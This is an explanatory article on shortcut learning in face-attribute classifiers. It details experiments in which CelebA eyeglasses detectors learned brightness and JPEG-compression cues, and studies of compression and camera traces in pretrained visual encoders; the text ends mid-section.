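# Shortcut learning in face-attribute classifiers: brightness, image quality and other nuisance factors

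## Celebrity face photographs and what a classifier can learn from them

An eyeglasses detector that works on photographs resembling its training pictures can fail on the same kind of photograph when the brightness changes. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, produced this failure deliberately by brightening training pictures of people with glasses, darkening pictures of people without them, and reversing the two at test time.

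Shortcut learning occurs when an image classifier (a program that assigns labels to pictures) relies on a property that accompanies a label in its training data, and then makes mistakes on pictures where the two don't occur together. Such properties include brightness, compression, background and the gender of the person in the picture. Much of the research uses a single collection of face photographs, which has many labels for each picture and many pictures of each person.

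### The photographs and their labels

CelebA, short for CelebFaces Attributes, contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) selected the images from an earlier face dataset, CelebFaces, for *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. The pictures come from the Internet, according to *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the page where the researchers' Hong Kong laboratory, MMLAB, offers the data for non-commercial research. Comparing CelebA with a smaller set of ordinary people's phone pictures, Liu and colleagues point out that professional photographers took the CelebA images. A detector that does well on all of CelebA has therefore been shown to work on only one, rather polished, kind of photograph.

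Each picture comes with an identity number for the person, the positions of five facial landmarks, and 40 yes/no attributes. Some attributes are fairly objective ("Eyeglasses", "Wearing Hat"), some are subjective ("Attractive", "Pointy Nose"), and one, "Blurry", describes the picture rather than the face. A professional labelling company supplied the values, but nobody has published the instructions it followed.

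The TensorFlow software library's dataset catalogue lists the official split as 162,770 photographs for training, 19,867 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 19,962 for the final test. The photographs are divided by person, so nobody in the test set also appears in the training set, which stops a classifier from scoring well by remembering faces. A classifier can still use brightness or background, because the people in the test set appear in the same sort of photograph as those in the training set.

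Glasses are rare in CelebA. Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue of image datasets, counts 13,193 pictures with the eyeglasses label, about 6.5% of the total. A program that always answered "no glasses" would therefore be right more than 93% of the time. By comparison, Liu and colleagues reported 99% accuracy for their own system and 94% for one of its older competitors. Because of this imbalance, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen balanced the test split in one of their eyeglasses experiments, keeping 2,578 images, half of them with glasses.

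CelebA's "eyeglasses" label almost certainly includes sunglasses. The attribute list has no separate entry for them, and Liu and colleagues write "sunglasses" when they name examples of their attributes. This matters because people wear sunglasses mostly outdoors, where the light is different. *SAGE* (2026) uses labels that separate reading glasses from sunglasses in FFHQ, another set of face photographs. A manual check of 3,437 FFHQ pictures that software had marked as showing eyewear found 2,636 with reading glasses, 762 with sunglasses and 39 with neither. Some of the 39 had face paint or the shadow of a hat brim around the eyes. No comparable breakdown is available for CelebA, so any result about its "eyeglasses" applies to an unknown mixture of clear and dark lenses.

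CelebA's labels are generally unreliable, but those for eyeglasses are among the most reliable. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels, and *MAAD-Face* (2020) puts the average accuracy across all 40 attributes at 85%. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 photographs and compared their answers for each attribute. The two disagreed about high cheekbones in 512 photographs, no better than chance, and about eyeglasses in 3. In all three, the person pictured had pushed the glasses up onto their head.

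Wu and colleagues then looked for duplicates, since the same picture often reaches a web collection twice, with different brightness or other edits. Among 5,068 such pairs, the two copies had different eyeglasses labels in only 10, against 860 for "Pointy Nose". Finally they compared the official labels with answers that two annotators had agreed on:

| Attribute | Wrong among "yes" labels | Wrong among "no" labels |
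|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.43% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.18% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.41% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |

The 0.43% error rate matters because so many pictures lack the glasses label. Across the whole dataset, it implies roughly 800 pictures in which the labellers missed the glasses, some 6% of all pictures of people wearing them. This is a loose estimate, based on four mistakes in a sample of 925. Still, labelling errors are far too rare to explain a detector that gets tens of percent of its test pictures wrong. Some of the identity numbers are also wrong. One cleaning effort cut the collection to 197,477 images of 9,996 people, and Wu and colleagues found a few more errors when they checked 100 identities in the cleaned version. These mistakes carry over into methods that compare photographs of the same person.

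The attributes also predict one another. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) gives the share of women among the pictures with each attribute: 21% for eyeglasses, 30% for hats, and almost 100% for heavy makeup. Women make up more than half of the duplicates that Wu and colleagues examined, so 21% is a strong imbalance. A person's gender therefore helps predict whether a picture contains glasses, even before any experimenter has altered it.

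### Why training lets brightness in

A neural network turns the numbers that make up an image, $x$, into a single raw score, the logit. A fixed formula converts the logit into a probability, say 0.9 for "glasses". The network's behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable weights, written together as $\theta$. For each training picture a loss $\ell$ measures how bad the answer was: it is close to zero when the network gave the correct label $y$ a high probability, and large when the network was confidently wrong. Training then changes the weights in many small steps, each of which tends to lower the average loss over the $n$ training images:

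$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}{n}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss for picture $i$, which depends on the picture's label $y_i$ and the network's logit $f_\theta(x_i)$.

Standard training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation, pools all the pictures and ignores who is in them. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen therefore call the result the pooled estimator.

Any property of the image that helps predict the label lowers the average loss, whether or not it has to do with frames or lenses. In an invented example, half the pictures show glasses. The frames are small and indistinct, so a rule based on frames alone gets 80% of the pictures right. A rule based on brightness alone gets 90% right, and the two rules make their mistakes independently. A classifier that uses only the frames and gives calibrated probabilities has an average loss of 0.50. Combining both cues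 lowers the loss to 0.25, so training favours the combination. But whenever the cues disagree, the combined classifier follows brightness, because nine-to-one odds outweigh four-to-one. It scores 90% as long as brightness predicts the label equally well, 50% if brightness becomes unrelated to the label, and 10% if the relationship reverses. A classifier using only the frames would score 80% in all three cases.

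Real frames are usually much easier to see than that, and a network could in principle rely on them alone. Networks often don't, and Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) collect several reasons why in their survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. One is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the cue that is easier to learn when two cues both work. In images the easy cues are often low-level ones such as background texture or a colour cast, as Delzer and Bender (2026) note in their comparison of remedies, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. A clean irrelevant cue can also predict the training labels better than a noisy relevant one. And a very large network can memorise the few training pictures that contradict the shortcut, after which they no longer push it towards anything better.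 Simplicity bias can't be the whole explanation, because Steinmann and colleagues also cite cases in which networks learned the irrelevant cue although it was no easier to learn.

### Core features, nuisance factors and groups

A core feature is a property that relates to the label in the same way across settings, such as the visible frame of a pair of glasses. A nuisance factor does not define the label but may predict it in the training data. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call this a "style" feature, and their examples include image quality, posture and point of view. A nuisance factor becomes a shortcut when a trained classifier uses it.

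Which features are core depends on the task, not just the picture. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is part of being an elephant, given that a child who has read about a patchwork elephant will recognise one in any colour. Surveys disagree about whether a spurious attribute can predict the label. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define it as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that an irrelevant property can match the label perfectly in the data and still be irrelevant. The objection seems right. If all the glasses wearers in a training set, and nobody else, stood in bright light, brightness would predict glasses perfectly but still wouldn't be part of what anyone means by glasses.

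To see whether a classifier has taken a shortcut, researchers sort the pictures into groups, each sharing one label and one value of the nuisance factor. Glasses and brightness give four: bright with glasses, dark with glasses, bright without, dark without. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest. Ye and colleagues write the corresponding loss as a maximum over groups $g$ where standard training has an average over pictures:

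$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

A classifier's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on the worst group when that group is small. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) reports a blond-hair classifier on CelebA with 95.9% average accuracy but 41.1% on its worst group.

Another way is to change the test pictures. Experimenters can create an induced correlation by altering or selecting training images so that the nuisance factor goes with the label. A flipped test set reverses that correlation, while a neutral one keeps only the correlations already in the original photographs, such as the one between glasses and gender. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen used both kinds of test set for brightness, and added another in which they brightened every picture regardless of the label.

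An ordinary test set is a poor way to detect shortcut learning because it usually comes from the same source as the training data and shares its correlations. Delzer and Bender observe that a classifier that depends on a shortcut therefore keeps its high score throughout development and loses it only once it is in use.

### Where the correlation comes from

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest how brightness could come to predict eyeglasses in photographs, although neither causes the other. People wear glasses, and especially sunglasses, more often outdoors, where pictures also tend to be brighter. The setting is then a common cause of both, and it is hidden because no label in CelebA records where a picture was taken. They present this as a possibility and did not measure how often CelebA's glasses wearers are outdoors. In their experiment, they changed the brightness with image-editing software.

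Behind the story is a small causal model. Let $Y$ be whether the person wears glasses and $\mathrm{ID}$ who the person is. Then

$$\text{core} \leftarrow k_{\text{core}}(Y, \mathrm{ID}), \qquad \text{style} \leftarrow k_{\text{style}}(Y, \mathrm{ID}, \varepsilon) + \Delta, \qquad \text{image} \leftarrow k_x(\text{core}, \text{style})$$

where each $k$ is some unknown function, $\varepsilon$ stands for chance variation, and $\Delta$ for a change from outside, such as stronger light. The arrows run from the label to the image: the person puts on glasses, and so glasses appear in the picture. The classifier works in the opposite direction, from effect back to cause. An outside change $\Delta$ reaches the style features and leaves the core features alone. Brighten a photograph with an editor and the frames are still there, but the brightness no longer tells you anything about where the person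 was standing.

In CelebA, the written label depends on the image, because a labelling company assigned it by looking at the finished picture. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen grant this, but their model treats the image as depending on the underlying fact, such as whether the person really had glasses on. The distinction between label and fact hardly matters for eyeglasses, where the written label is nearly always correct, but it could matter a good deal for "Bald".

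Here, the confounder in the strict causal sense is being outdoors. Many machine learning papers call the brightness itself the confounder, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

Even without a common cause in the world, chance or the way people collect a dataset can create a correlation that exists only in that dataset. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained some of their detectors on fewer than 300 photographs of ten people. In a sample that small, the wearers may happen to stand against darker backgrounds, or to be women more often than usual. More data removes chance correlations like these, but the outdoor effect would be just as strong in ten million photographs.

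### Correlation, encoded information and use

Two steps separate the correlation between glasses and gender in CelebA from the conclusion that the eyeglasses detector relies on gender, and each step needs its own evidence.

The correlation is in the photographs, and anyone can count it without training a network. Whether a network's activations contain information about gender is a separate question, but they often do, even when the network wasn't trained to predict gender. Liu and colleagues trained a network only to tell people apart, with no attribute labels, and then averaged the faces that gave high, medium and low responses in each unit. From high to low, one unit's average faces changed smoothly in gender, and another's in race. The network had learned this information because it helps tell one person from another.

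A network may encode gender without using it to decide whether someone is wearing glasses. To establish whether it uses gender, one has to change either the property itself or the network's encoding of it and see whether the answers change. A flipped test set changes the property. Steinmann and colleagues describe a method from medical imaging research, called ShorT, that changes how strongly a model encodes an attribute such as age and then measures the effect on its performance and fairness. If the model's errors stay the same when it encodes age more strongly, there is little reason to call age a shortcut. The figure of 21% women among CelebA's glasses wearers is therefore a reason to suspect that an eyeglasses detector uses gender, but it isn't proof.

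### Demographic bias and adversarial examples

When the nuisance factor is gender, race or age, a shortcut is also a form of demographic bias. Steinmann and colleagues argue that the technical differences between shortcuts and demographic bias are small, even where the reasons for concern differ, and that remedies for one can often work for the other. But a classifier can also do worse on one population without a shortcut, because it saw few examples of that population or because their labels were bad. A brightness shortcut may also be unrelated to demographic group.

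Adversarial examples are pictures with tiny changes computed to make a particular classifier fail. A change in brightness is cruder and can happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues connect the two problems through simplicity bias, which can leave a classifier's decision boundary so close to many pictures that a small change is enough to move them across it. An attacker can also plant a shortcut on purpose by adding a coloured patch to some training pictures and giving them all the same label. The classifier then gives that label to any picture with the patch, whatever else the picture shows. It is less clear that one method can fix both problems. One version of the training penalty that Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use against brightness has the same form as a published defence against adversarial examples, and tests of that defence have given mixed results.

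## An eyeglasses detector that learned brightness

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen first described the brightness experiment in an appendix to *Guarding Against Adversarial Domain Shifts with Counterfactual Regularization* (2017) and plotted its error rates. A 2019 version of the paper, titled *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, gives the main rates as numbers.

They trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs and used 5,344 in each test set. Their account of the experiment doesn't give the share of pictures with glasses, which determines how often a detector would be wrong by guessing. The share in the test sets was probably half, because the balanced test and validation splits from their other eyeglasses experiment contain 2,578 and 2,766 pictures, which add up to exactly 5,344. If so, guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The training set could also have been balanced,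 since the training split contains about 10,500 pictures with glasses.

### The brightness manipulation

For each picture, the experimenters drew a random number $e$ from an exponential distribution with a mean of 20. This distribution gives many small values and a few very large ones. Half the draws are below 14, and about one in twenty is above 60. They then set the brightness of the picture, as a percentage of the original, to

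$$b = \max(0,\; 100 + y\,e)$$

where $y$ is $+1$ if the person wears glasses and $-1$ if not. They made the change with ImageMagick, an image-editing program, and left its settings for colour saturation and hue at 100, which means no change.

A few draws show what the formula does to training pictures, and what happens when the sign is reversed for the flipped test set:

| Draw $e$ | Training, glasses | Training, no glasses | Flipped, glasses | Flipped, no glasses |
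|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105% | 95% | 95% | 105% |
| 14 | 114% | 86% | 86% | 114% |
| 60 | 160% | 40% | 40% | 160% |
| 120 | 220% | 0% | 0% | 220% |

The formula needs a floor at zero, as the last row shows. A draw of 120 would otherwise give a picture without glasses a brightness of minus 20%, but the floor makes the picture completely black instead. About one draw in 150 is large enough to turn a picture black, so a balanced training set would contain about 67 black pictures, all labeled "no glasses".

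Most of the changes are much milder. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call them "quite subtle in many cases", and 22% of the draws change the brightness by less than five percentage points. A person comparing the edited picture with the original might not notice such a change, and the network is never given the original.

The brightness of each training picture changes by a random amount, always upward if the person wears glasses and always downward if not. This rule is much stricter than the outdoor story that inspired it, since many people wear glasses indoors or go without them outdoors.

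Even so, a picture's final brightness isn't enough to determine its label. The photographs differed in brightness before editing, and the formula scales each one's original brightness. A photo of someone wearing glasses in a dim restaurant, brightened to 114% of its original level, can still be darker than a photo of someone without glasses on a beach, dimmed to 86%. A detector that used only brightness would therefore make mistakes on the training pictures too.

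### The detector and the four test sets

The detector was a small convolutional network, a neural network that slides small filters across an image to pick up local patterns. It had four layers of filters and a final layer that combined their outputs into a decision. The layer sizes that Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen list imply about 273,000 adjustable weights, roughly a hundredth of the number in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

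The detector's input was a colour image of 64 by 48 pixels. At that size, a thin wire frame can be less than a pixel wide, leaving only a faint smudge around the eyes. A change in brightness affects every pixel and is mostly preserved when the image is shrunk. The low resolution therefore probably made the glasses harder to learn but had little effect on the brightness shortcut.

The experimenters used standard training with a mild penalty on large weights, and repeated the training five times on the same data. The reported error rates are averages over these runs. The repetition guards against an unlucky start, but it doesn't show how much the results would change with a different selection of 20,000 photographs.

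The four test sets differ in what the experimenters did to the brightness:

| Test set | With glasses | Without glasses | Error of standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (matching) | brightened | darkened | 4% |
| 2 (flipped) | darkened | brightened | 37% |
| 3 (neutral) | unaltered | unaltered | plotted only |
| 4 (all brightened) | brightened | brightened | plotted only; poor |

The detector's error rate was 0% on the training pictures. It misclassified about 210 pictures in the matching set and about 1,980 in the flipped set.

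Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen show three of the pictures that the detector got wrong. It gave two people with glasses probabilities of only 0.21 and 0.14 of wearing them, and it gave a person without glasses a probability of 0.87. All three probabilities are well away from 0.5, but three selected pictures can't establish how confident the detector usually was.

The 37% error rate also means that the detector still used the glasses, although brightness outweighed them in a large minority of cases. If it had responded only to the direction of the brightness change, it would have got nearly every picture in the flipped set wrong. But it got 63% right, presumably because in many pictures the frames were clear enough, or the change in brightness small enough, for the glasses to determine its answer.

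### When every picture is brighter

Test set 4 is more realistic than the flipped set. A new camera or a sunnier location could easily make all the pictures brighter, whereas no camera would darken only the people who wear glasses. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen report that the detector did poorly on test set 4 too.

Any error on test set 4 beyond about four percentage points must come from bare faces that the detector took to be wearing glasses once they were brighter. The experimenters brightened the pictures of people with glasses in both test set 4 and the matching set, and the detector's total error on the matching set was 4%. Even if every one of those mistakes involved a person with glasses, such pictures would add only about four percentage points to the error on test set 4.

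This helps with the interpretation of the flipped set. There, one might think, the detector failed because it had never seen a darkened picture of someone with glasses, and networks often do badly on unfamiliar input. But unfamiliarity alone doesn't predict which way the mistakes will go. In test set 4 the unfamiliar pictures are bright bare faces, and the detector's mistakes on them are all in the direction that the training correlation would predict. (With only two possible answers a wrong answer has to be "glasses", so the telling fact is that brightening alone produces so many of them.)

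Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen name only test sets 2 and 4 as failures. They presumably left out the unaltered pictures deliberately, since they list them as a failure in their companion experiment on compression. If the detector did reasonably well on unaltered pictures, it was probably because their brightness doesn't strongly favour either answer, so the detector can use the frames instead. If so, a shortcut that shows up on a flipped test set can go unnoticed on a neutral one.

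### Extra copies and weaker changes

The reported failure on test set 4 comes from a variant of the experiment in which 2,000 of the 20,000 training pictures were second copies of photographs already in the set, each with a newly sampled brightness. Standard training still produced a detector that failed on both the flipped and the brightened pictures, although seeing the same face at different brightness levels might be expected to teach a network that brightness is irrelevant.

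The reason is that the copies followed the same rule as the originals. If the first copy of a picture with glasses had a brightness of 105%, the second might have 130%, but never 80%. The copies added variation in brightness within each class but did not weaken the relation between brightness and glasses. The experimenters would have had to include darkened pictures with glasses and brightened pictures without them to weaken it.

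They also repeated the experiment with weaker changes, drawing $e$ from distributions with means of 5 and 10. They show the results as bar charts without printed values and don't comment on how the error changed with the mean. The rates of 4% and 37% apply only to a mean of 20.

The shortcut is probably weaker at the lower means. Suppose, in an invented example, that half the photographs show glasses and that their natural brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25% of the average. A simple rule labels a photograph "glasses" whenever it is brighter than the original average.

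| Mean of $e$ | Median change in brightness | Changes below 5 points | Accuracy of the brightness rule (invented example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 points | 63% | about 58% |
| 10 | 7 points | 39% | about 64% |
| 20 | 14 points | 22% | about 73% |

With a mean of 5, the rule is barely better than guessing, because natural differences in brightness between the photographs are larger than most of the edits. With a mean of 20, it is right almost three times out of four. That is far below the real detector's 96% on the matching set, so the detector must have combined brightness with something else, most obviously the glasses. A network may also estimate exposure better than this rule does, for instance by comparing the face with the background, so even the weaker edits could be more useful to it than the table suggests.

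The missing numbers at means of 5 and 10 matter because a natural correlation between brightness and glasses would probably be weak, and those two settings come closest to testing whether standard training learns a weak correlation.

### Other explanations for the errors

The pictures with glasses are darkened in the flipped set, which can hide the frames, but this can explain only a small part of the 37% error. About one in twenty of these pictures falls below 40% of its original brightness. In a balanced test set that is about 133 pictures, of which about 18 are entirely black. If the detector missed all 133, they would account for 2.5 percentage points of the error. Milder darkening leaves most frames visible, although it reduces the contrast.

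Brightening a picture to 160% of its original brightness can also make areas that were already light turn pure white and lose their detail. An overexposed forehead or background is then a sign of editing, and in the training set it always occurs with glasses. The network may have learned to recognise this overexposure rather than the general level of light. Test set 4 can't separate the two, because the experimenters brightened those pictures with the same editing program. Testing the network on unedited photographs that were bright when taken would show which one it learned.

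Whether the detector responded to general brightness or to traces of the edit matters little for the claim that it used an irrelevant cue, but it does matter for predicting failures in practice. A detector that responds to general brightness would make mistakes on a sunny day, whereas one that responds to traces of the edit might handle natural sunlight well and fail only on edited pictures. Re-saving the files can't explain the result, because the editing program wrote a new JPEG file for every picture it changed, and it did so for both classes in both the training set and the flipped set.

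Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen don't report how the same network does on the flipped set after training on the same photographs at their original brightness. This control would show how hard the flipped pictures are in themselves, because the network would have no induced correlation to learn. The closest substitute is a network they trained on the altered pictures with an added penalty, called CoRe. That network got 25% of the flipped set wrong, so at least 12 of the 37 percentage points of error were avoidable with the same architecture. The remaining 25 may come from a mixture of difficult pictures and a shortcut that the penalty didn't remove.

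None of this seriously threatens the main conclusion. The error rises ninefold from the matching set to the flipped set, which differ in the direction of the brightness change. Because the experimenters set the brightness themselves, they can attribute the rise to their edits far more securely than if they had compared bright and dark photographs from the Internet, which also differ in setting, clothing and many other ways.

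### Brightness in unaltered CelebA photographs

The experiment shows that standard training can produce an eyeglasses detector that depends on brightness, but not that detectors trained on ordinary CelebA photographs do. For those detectors to depend on brightness, it would have to predict glasses in the unaltered photographs, and standard training would have to pick up a correlation that is probably much weaker than the one the experiment introduced.

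Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how brightness and eyeglasses are related in CelebA, although the simplest version requires only the existing labels and the average pixel value of each photograph. Dark lenses could make photographs of people in sunglasses darker on average, even if the sun made their surroundings brighter. Measuring the background or the cheeks separately would avoid this. Only about a fifth of the pictures with glasses show women, so any difference in how photographers light men and women would also appear as a difference between people with and without glasses. One would therefore have to compare people with and without glasses separately for each sex.

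Some indirect evidence suggests that lighting also affects gender classifiers trained on unaltered faces, where nobody edited the pictures to tie lighting to gender. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (2021) uses a face generator to produce series of artificial faces along which a classifier's answer changes, then asks people what else changes in them. It tests two gender classifiers this way, one trained on CelebA and the other on FFHQ, and reports two previously unlisted biases: lighting, and baldness or hair length. Because a generator can alter several things at once, this method isolates the effect of lighting less cleanly than the brightness experiment does. A gender classifier may also rely on lighting where an eyeglasses detector doesn't.

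Another test points to a smaller effect. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), researchers trained a classifier on CelebA's "Attractive" label and gave it brightened copies of photographs. They were looking for skin-colour bias and used brightening as a crude comparison for a more elaborate way of changing the pictures. Brightening the pictures changed the classifier's probabilities more than flipping them left to right did, but the bias values calculated from brightening were negligible. This is compatible with brightening raising the probability for some pictures and lowering it for others, with no consistent direction. The correlation induced in the eyeglasses experiment should shift probabilities consistently in one direction.

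Attractiveness is also a far vaguer target than eyeglasses. A classifier for it may have to rely on many weak cues, whereas a network can usually detect frames if the picture is sharp enough. I would therefore expect brightness to matter less for an eyeglasses detector trained on unaltered, full-size photographs than for either of these classifiers, but nobody has tested this.

It is also unclear whether newer networks would learn the same shortcut. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest trying their method on larger networks such as ResNet, which are usually already trained to ignore a range of known style features. That training often includes changes in brightness, so a network that starts from the resulting weights might rely less on brightness, and higher resolution would make the frames easier to detect. But a larger network can also detect subtler differences in exposure, and using them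 would still help it fit training data in which brightness is correlated with eyeglasses.

Nobody seems to have published a repetition of the brightness experiment with a modern network, although the experimenters released their software and the code for some of their results. Delzer and Bender's recent comparison of remedies uses CelebA at 128 by 128 pixels, but its nuisance factors are a watermark of varying opacity in one task and the person's gender in a task about blond hair. The 37% error rate therefore still comes from one small network and one research group's edits.

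## Compression and camera traces that people cannot see

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ran a similar experiment to the brightness one, this time re-saving the pictures of people with glasses at a lower JPEG quality. They describe the edits as barely visible, but the detector got 65% of the flipped test set wrong, compared with 37% in the brightness experiment.

### What JPEG compression does to a picture

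JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, makes files smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. The program that saves the picture first separates brightness from colour, and often keeps the colour at only half the resolution in each direction. It then cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. For each pattern, it works out the amount $c$ that the block contains and rounds it to a multiple of a step size $s$:

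$$\hat{c} = s \times \mathrm{round}(c/s)$$

Amounts smaller than half a step become zero, and the pattern disappears from the block. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, because people see those less well. The quality setting, a number from 1 to 100, makes all the steps larger or smaller together. With the standard step sizes that most software uses, the finest checkerboard fares as follows:

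| Quality | Step size | The checkerboard disappears if it varies by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 2.4 grey levels either way, out of 256 |
| 75 | 50 | 6 |
| 50 | 99 | 12 |
| 40 | 124 | 15 |
| 30 | 164 | 20 |

A person looking at the compressed picture sees a face, perhaps slightly softer than before. A network's filters compare neighbouring pixels throughout the picture, and training strengthens any filter whose output helps to predict the label. One block is weak evidence of compression, since a smooth cheek has little fine detail to lose. But the program applies the same rounding to every block, so a network can add up small signs from the whole picture, such as missing fine detail and faint edges every eight pixels.

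The eyeglasses network received pictures of only 64 by 48 pixels, which limits the traces it could have used. If the experimenters compressed the photographs before shrinking them, the shrinking would have blurred the finest detail in every picture, compressed or not. The network would then have needed coarser traces, such as smeared colour or the rounding of each block's average brightness to steps of about 3.4 grey levels at quality 30. If they shrank the photographs first, each picture had only 48 blocks, but the fine traces were intact.

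### The eyeglasses experiment with compression

The training set again had 20,000 CelebA photographs. For each picture with glasses, the experimenters drew a quality setting from a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and re-saved the picture at that setting with ImageMagick. They did not change the pictures without glasses. In the flipped test set, they re-saved only the pictures without glasses.

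Standard training gave an error rate of 0% on the training pictures, 2% on the matching test set and 65% on the flipped test set. Adding second copies of the glasses pictures, re-saved at newly drawn quality levels, made no noticeable difference.

Compression points to the wrong answer in every picture of the flipped set. The error rate is therefore the share of pictures on which the detector's answer matched the compression rather than the face. An error rate above 50% means the detector followed the compression more often than the glasses and did worse than random guessing.

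Hidden glasses frames can't explain such a result. A detector that couldn't see the glasses would have to guess, which gives an error of 50% on a balanced test set. The flipped set also contains the glasses wearers in their original, sharper photographs. If half the pictures show glasses, as was probably the case in the brightness experiment, the faces without glasses can contribute at most 50 percentage points of error. At least 15 points must come from the untouched pictures with glasses, so the detector missed the glasses in at least 30% of those.

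Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tested the detector on a set of unaltered pictures and on a set in which they re-saved every picture. They plotted the two error rates without giving the numbers, but the rates must add up to about 67%. The unaltered set combines the glasses wearers from the flipped set with the bare faces from the matching set, and the re-saved set combines the other two halves. Together they contain the same four kinds of picture as the matching and flipped sets, whose error rates are 2% and 65%. Either the unaltered set or the re-saved set must therefore have an error rate of a third or more, even though neither reverses the correlation.

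Testing on unaltered pictures is also different here than it was for brightness, where such pictures favoured neither answer strongly. In the compression experiment, all the training pictures without glasses were unaltered, so an ordinary, good-quality photograph of a person with glasses has the image quality that went with bare faces in training.

### Why compression outweighed the glasses more often than brightness did

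The experimenters don't explain the gap between 65% and 37%, so what follows is inference. The most likely reason is that compression was the more reliable cue. Re-saving separated the classes completely, so a rule based only on whether a picture had been re-saved would classify every training picture correctly. No rule based on brightness alone could do that, because brightness overlapped between the classes. When one cue is that reliable, the average loss can come close to zero before the network has learned much about frames.

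The glasses themselves may also have been a weaker cue in the flipped set. The network saw glasses only in degraded training pictures, so it may have learned to recognise smudged frames. If so, the sharp frames in the flipped set would have been a poorer match.

A test with weaker compression makes the comparison with brightness less secure. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen repeated the experiment with mean qualities of 40 and 50, and report that standard training performed very differently in the two settings. They suggest that at 50 the image quality may no longer predict the label well enough. Yet if the original files were of clearly higher quality, re-saving at 50 would still separate the classes almost perfectly. Perhaps the trace was too faint for a small network to detect in such small pictures. The step sizes at quality 50 are only a fifth smaller than at 40, so a modest change in the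 edit seems to have changed the outcome a lot. Brightness and compression have no common scale, and milder compression might well have misled the detector less than the brightness edits did.

Compression could come to predict glasses without anyone intending it. Since glasses are rare in CelebA, a developer might add pictures of glasses wearers from another website. If that site compresses its photographs more heavily, the added pictures will have stronger compression artifacts, which people looking through them probably wouldn't notice.

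### Traces in large pretrained encoders

A developer today would probably not train a small network from scratch. A common approach is to take a pretrained encoder, freeze its weights, and train a simple classifier on the numbers it produces for each picture. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether those numbers contain information about compression and cameras. They used 47 encoders from three families:

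- 24 vision-language encoders, such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions
- 11 supervised encoders, which learned to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs
- 12 self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels or captions

The researchers re-saved each training picture at one of six compression settings: quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution. They then trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers, to identify the setting. They chose the settings at random so that a picture's content could not help the classifier. They did the same for three strengths of sharpening, three sizes, and four methods of calculating new pixels when resizing.

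With the best vision-language encoders, the classifier identified the JPEG setting of ImageNet pictures more than 80% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It also exceeded 80% for sharpening and resizing, where guessing gives 33%. The resizing method was the hardest to identify. A vision-language encoder with the ConvNeXt architecture, a modern convolutional design, gave the best results on all four tasks. ConvNeXt encoders trained only on ImageNet labels also retained a lot of this information, while self-supervised encoders generally retained the least.

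These edits are far milder than those in the eyeglasses experiment. At quality 75 the rounding steps are less than a third as large as at quality 30. Greater size and more training data evidently don't stop an encoder from picking up traces of compression. Most of these encoders also take pictures of at least 224 by 224 pixels, which preserve much more of the trace than pictures of 64 by 48 pixels do.

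Camera traces are harder to test because nobody can change which camera took a photograph. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their Exif tags, which record the camera's model and settings. People photograph different things with different cameras, so a classifier could guess the camera from the subject. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, a blog post about the study, gives the example of night-time photographs, which often have a high ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light). To limit this, the researchers covered the central 95% of each picture and never put the same photographer's work in both the training and test sets.

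Guessing among nine camera manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Using only the remaining border of the picture, the manufacturer could be identified more than 20% of the time with every vision-language encoder, and more than 30% with some. No self-supervised encoder passed 30%. The differences between encoder families were smaller than for compression, and self-supervised encoders gave the best results for some camera properties. An earlier version of the study had shown a wider gap, but the encoders cropped the pictures differently in that version.

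### When the traces change the answer

Information in an encoder is only a potential shortcut. To test whether it affected content recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test picture by a vote among the most similar training pictures. They varied which training pictures shared the test picture's JPEG setting, so that in one arrangement only pictures of the correct class shared it and in another only pictures of the wrong classes did.

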